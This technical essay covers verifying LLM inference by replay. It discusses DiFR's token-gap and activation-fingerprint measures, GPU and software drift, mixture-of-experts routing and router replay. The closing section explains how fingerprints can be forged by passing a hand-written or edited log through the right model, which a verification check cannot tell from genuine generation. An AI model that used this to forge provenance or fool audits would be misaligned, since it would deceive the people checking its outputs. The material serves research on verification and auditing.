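Researchers often have to replay a run without the GPU or software that produced it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such a replay departs from the live run. Its purpose was to check companies that sell access to open models, since a customer who pays for the full model might receive a compressed one. Generating the text again wouldn't show which model the company used, because runs of the full model also differ from one another. The paper's method, divergence from reference (DiFR), instead feeds the recorded prompt and output through a trusted copy of the model in one teacher-forced pass.

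Karvonen and colleagues tested two dense models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which use all their weights for every token, and one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in up to 512 tokens each. In the reference setup, vLLM ran the model in BF16 on one H200 GPU. Four variants did the same calculation with different rounding. They used four H200s, one A100 (an older GPU), four A100s, or one H200 with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. Other setups contained deliberate errors, such as a KV cache stored in 8 bits or weights compressed to 4 bits.

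The replay always used the reference setup. Even the reference runs differed from their replays in one way, because the replay processed tokens in parallel instead of generating them one at a time.

### Choosing again with the same seed

The models sampled at a temperature of 1, so a replay that drew its own random numbers would often prefer a different token even if its scores were perfect. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by giving the replay the live run's seed. vLLM draws a random number $g_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's score $\ell_i$, and picks the token with the highest total:

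$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i,$$

where $T$ is the temperature. With the same seed, the random numbers are the same in both runs. The first DiFR measure is the gap between the replay's highest total and the total it gives the recorded token. If the replay would have chosen the recorded token, the gap is 0.

Suppose the live scores are 2.00 for "open" and 1.50 for "close", and the random numbers added to them are 0.10 and 0.58. The totals are 2.10 and 2.08, so the live run picks "open". If the replay's scores are 1.99 and 1.52, its totals are 2.09 and 2.10, so "close" has the higher total by 0.01.

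*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared the top choices of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. Only 62 of 32,640 choices changed, all of them among the 4.3% where the two best scores were within 0.05 of each other.

### How far each model drifted

Karvonen and colleagues state that more than 98% of tokens matched. The match rate was about 99% for the two dense models in every honest setup. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it ranged from 99.9% in the reference setup to 97% on one A100 and 95% with Hugging Face's software.

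Even when 99% of tokens match, almost every text can change in a rerun. If mismatches were independent, a 512-token text would have none only 0.6% of the time. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* uses a stricter test, in which each GPU generates its own text and a problem counts as divergent if any two types of GPU produce different tokens.

The match rate also doesn't measure how large the disagreements are. The table gives the 99.9th percentile of the gap, so about one token in 1,000 has a larger gap.

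| Setup of the live run | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H200, vLLM (reference) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Four H200s, vLLM | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| One A100, vLLM | 0.12 | 0.22 | 4.02 |
| Four A100s, vLLM | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| One H200, Hugging Face | 0.12 | 0.21 | 5.24 |
| Error: 8-bit KV cache | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.80 |
| Error: 4-bit weights | 2.69 | 3.11 | 3.07 |

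For Qwen3-8B, a different GPU or different software added almost nothing to the gap already present in the reference runs. The 8-bit cache produced a gap about six times as large.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two of the honest setups had larger gaps than the 8-bit cache. A gap of 4.02 normally means that the relative probability of two tokens changed by a factor of more than 55. But the software discards unlikely tokens before it samples, so a tiny change in the scores could also produce a large gap if the live run just barely discarded a token that the replay kept.

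These large gaps were rare on the A100, where only one token in 100 had a gap above 0.61. The same share of tokens had gaps above 1.35 with 4-bit weights and above 2.26 with Hugging Face's software. A legitimate change of software can therefore produce larger gaps than compressing the weights. The 4-bit model's choices still differed from the recorded tokens more often, on 7% of tokens compared with 5% for Hugging Face's software.

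Four A100s gave a gap of only 0.75, so the type of GPU can't be the whole explanation. Karvonen and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the drift comes mainly from the mixture-of-experts design or from how current software implements it. They didn't compare which experts the two runs used.

### How a router enlarges a small difference

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each token goes to 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. The layer converts the chosen experts' scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to take a weighted average of the experts' outputs.

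A small layer with three experts shows what can go wrong. For a given token, experts A, B and C would output 4, 10 and −10, and the router picks two of them.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Experts used | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live run | 2.000 | 1.001 | 1.000 | A and B | 5.615 |
| Replay | 2.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | A and C | 0.235 |
| Replay with the recorded choice | 2.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | A and B | 5.612 |

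B's score fell by only 0.002, but C overtook it and the output dropped by 96%. In a dense layer, a change this small would normally change the output only slightly.

Real swaps usually have smaller effects, because experts with similar ranks often produce similar results. *HDA-MoE* (2026) replaced one chosen expert at a time with one that had narrowly missed selection. When the replaced expert was not the top-ranked one, the average cosine similarity between the old and new outputs was 0.949 across four models. For two vectors of equal length, that similarity means a relative distance of about 32%. This is still far more than ordinary rounding error, but it applies only to the experts' output, which the network adds to its existing vector.

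Swapping the top-ranked expert had a larger effect, so models that use a single expert per layer are especially vulnerable to swaps. In these models, any swap replaces the whole output. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) discusses this case and calls replaying the router's choices the most important mixture-of-experts-specific change for stable training.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, counted how often swaps happen. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then passed the recorded tokens through Megatron, a program for training large models. About 10% of the routers chose differently in Megatron. The choice differed in at least one layer for 94% of tokens, and in about six layers for the average token.

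### Recording the router's choices

Ma and colleagues save the list of chosen experts during generation and impose it on the replay. They call the method rollout routing replay, or R3. Let $R$ be the set of experts the live run chose at a given layer and token, $x'$ the replay's input to that layer, and $s'_i$ the replay's own score for expert $i$. The layer then computes

$$y' = \sum_{i \in R} \frac{e^{s'_i}}{\sum_{j \in R} e^{s'_j}}\, E_i(x'),$$

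where $E_i$ is expert $i$. The choice comes from the record, but the weights come from the replay's scores, which training needs so that it can adjust the router. In the example with three experts, this brings the output back to 5.612. The remaining error of about 0.04% comes from B's slightly different score.

R3 reduced the KL divergence between the two programs' output probabilities from 0.00154 to 0.00075. The dense model Qwen3-8B had a divergence of 0.00064 in the same comparison, so recording the experts removed most of the extra mismatch. Tokens with a large difference in probability became about ten times rarer, roughly as rare as in the dense model. In training, R3 added 3.45% to the time per token. Ma and colleagues didn't measure the activations inside the network.

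The mismatch can also grow as the weights change. In one training run without R3, about 10% of tokens eventually had probabilities that differed by more than a factor of two between the programs. With R3, the share stayed below 0.01%.

For an agent with many turns, the server may reuse its KV cache for earlier text and never run the routers on it again. Ma and colleagues therefore store the expert choices alongside the cache. *Miles v0.1* keeps them with the token IDs for the whole run, using one 32-bit number for each expert chosen at each layer for each token. It stores no choices for the last token, because the live run never processes it. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with routers, so the choices take 1,536 bytes per token, or about 154 megabytes for 100,000 tokens. Saving the outputs of all the layers would take more than 100 times as much space.

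A faulty routing record can be worse than none. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, describes an early version that shifted the record by one position, so each token went through the experts chosen for its neighbour. The two programs then agreed less on every measure than they did without routing replay. In a separate fault, a buffer was too small for long runs, and the software silently filled the missing choices with zeros. After the developers enlarged the buffer, the record covered more than 99.8% of tokens, and the router chose the experts for the rest itself.

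### What a routing record leaves out

*Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that R3 doesn't reproduce the whole original computation, since the inputs to each layer and the router's scores may still differ. An interpretability researcher doesn't have to train the router, so they could also save and replay its scores, which would keep both the choice of experts and the weight given to each expert's output the same as in the original run.

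*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) did this for compressed versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and another mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE. It ran each compressed model once normally and once with the original model's router scores. With 8-bit compression, routing accounted for 48–66% of the changes in the top-ranked token. With 4-bit compression it accounted for only 7–15%, although 40–57% of the expert selections had changed, because the errors from the 4-bit weights were so large that correcting the routing made little difference.

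Routing may therefore matter most when the other differences are small, as they are after a change of GPU, but the experiment didn't test that case. Some of the routing effect at 8 bits may also have come from exact ties, because BF16 has so few digits that two experts can receive the same score.

*miniTE* (2026) compared a training program with a generation program on four prompts, with both using a 4-bit number format. Even when the two programs used the same experts, the outputs of the experts' second matrix multiplication differed by 8% to 76%, depending on the layer. An ordinary BF16 replay should match considerably more closely, because BF16 is much more precise than the 4-bit format.

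### Comparing the activations directly

Matching tokens can hide differences in the activations, so the second DiFR measure compares the activations themselves. Sending them in full would take thousands of numbers per token, so Karvonen and colleagues compress them. The live run and the replay multiply their activation vectors, $a$ and $a'$, by the same random matrix $P$, which turns each into a short list of numbers called a fingerprint. The measure is the distance between the two fingerprints:

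$$d = \lVert Pa - Pa' \rVert.$$

If $a$ is (3, 4), $a'$ is (3, 4.05) and $P$ is the single row (0.6, 0.8), the fingerprints are 5 and 5.04. They are 0.04 apart, while the full vectors are 0.05 apart. If the row were (1, 0) instead, both fingerprints would be 3 and would not show the difference. With more rows, the distance between fingerprints reflects the distance between the full vectors more reliably.

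Karvonen and colleagues measure how well these distances separate honest setups from wrong ones using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sample from a wrong setup has a larger measured difference than one from an honest setup. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with 4-bit weights, two tokens were enough for an AUC of 0.9997. Doing as well with the token gap took about 300 tokens, because most tokens match and don't help distinguish the setups. The 8-bit KV cache was harder to detect and took around 16 tokens.

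Error from ordinary rounding is therefore usually much smaller than error from 4-bit weights, but an AUC does not measure the size of the difference, and the paper gives no relative distances. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded Hugging Face's software from the honest group in their main results for Qwen3-30B-A3B because they judged its drift too large to count as harmless. When they included it, they could still detect 4-bit weights easily, but the 8-bit cache became hard to distinguish from honest runs.

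The comparison covers one activation vector per token, which Karvonen and colleagues call a "hidden state" without naming the layer it comes from. TOPLOC, an earlier method they compare with theirs, uses the 128 largest values from the final layer. Drift in the other layers across GPUs and software remains unmeasured, so a probe on a middle layer could be more or less affected than these results suggest.

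*How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* describes similar tests in dozens of setups. In nearly every case, repeating a run in the same setup gave identical bits, and the differences between setups were consistent. A replay on another type of GPU could still reveal a different compression method or attention algorithm, but not a different order of addition, because changing the GPU caused differences of about the same size. A close match on another GPU is therefore good evidence that the model and number format are right, but little evidence of how the live server batched its requests.

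### Avoiding the drift

The easiest way to reduce drift is to replay the text in the software that generated it. Researchers often use Hugging Face's software because it makes activations easy to access, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B it caused the largest drift of any honest setup. *vLLM-Lens* collects activations inside vLLM, including from models split across several GPUs.

If the original type of GPU is unavailable, a program may be able to imitate it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly. This would let the live server keep its fast kernels, but the researcher would need to know which GPU, kernels and batch shapes the server used.

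Another approach removes rounding differences from the live run itself. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) runs the whole model on integers, whose sums are the same in any order. Qwen3-30B-A3B's routers then selected the same experts on every type of hardware and software tested, provided the numerical settings and the order of execution stayed fixed. The live agent has to use the integer version too, because replaying a BF16 run in integers would be a different calculation.

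### Reconstructing a text and generating it

Karvonen and colleagues stress that a perfect match between the fingerprints from the live run and the replay shows only that the activations belong to the text ("reconstructability"), not that the model wrote it ("generation authenticity"). A dishonest company could write an answer by hand, pass it through the right model once, and submit the resulting fingerprints. The check would succeed because the replay performs the same calculation on the same tokens.

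Qwen3.6-27B can produce valid fingerprints for an agent's log that GPT-5.6-sol wrote. If someone edits a sentence in the log before the replay, the model computes the correct activations for the edited version, and they may not look unusual. Fingerprints saved during the live run would expose the edit, because the activations would no longer match from that sentence onwards, but they would not expose text that someone had substituted before computing the fingerprints.

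*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained on computers that its developers did not need to trust. TOPLOC verified the computation up to 100 times faster than the text could be generated, and separate tests covered the sampling and the data.

The seed-matched token gap is one way to test the sampling. If the model wrote the text with the recorded seed, the replay should select almost every recorded token. A single match is weak evidence because many tokens are nearly certain under any seed. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B with the wrong seed, 85% of tokens still matched, but the gaps over about 100 tokens distinguished the wrong seed from the right one almost perfectly. Saving the seed lets a researcher check where the text came from. The 2026 conference version of *DiFR* notes that this check can be applied retroactively to any logged request.

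With greedy decoding, no seed is needed, because the recorded token should always have the highest score. Karvonen and colleagues used this to test five companies that served Llama-3.1-8B, replaying about 500,000 tokens from each. One company's results fell between those of the full BF16 model and the same model with an 8-bit KV cache. Three others differed more from the BF16 model, but two of them used an older chat template, so the live model and the replay probably received different prompt tokens.
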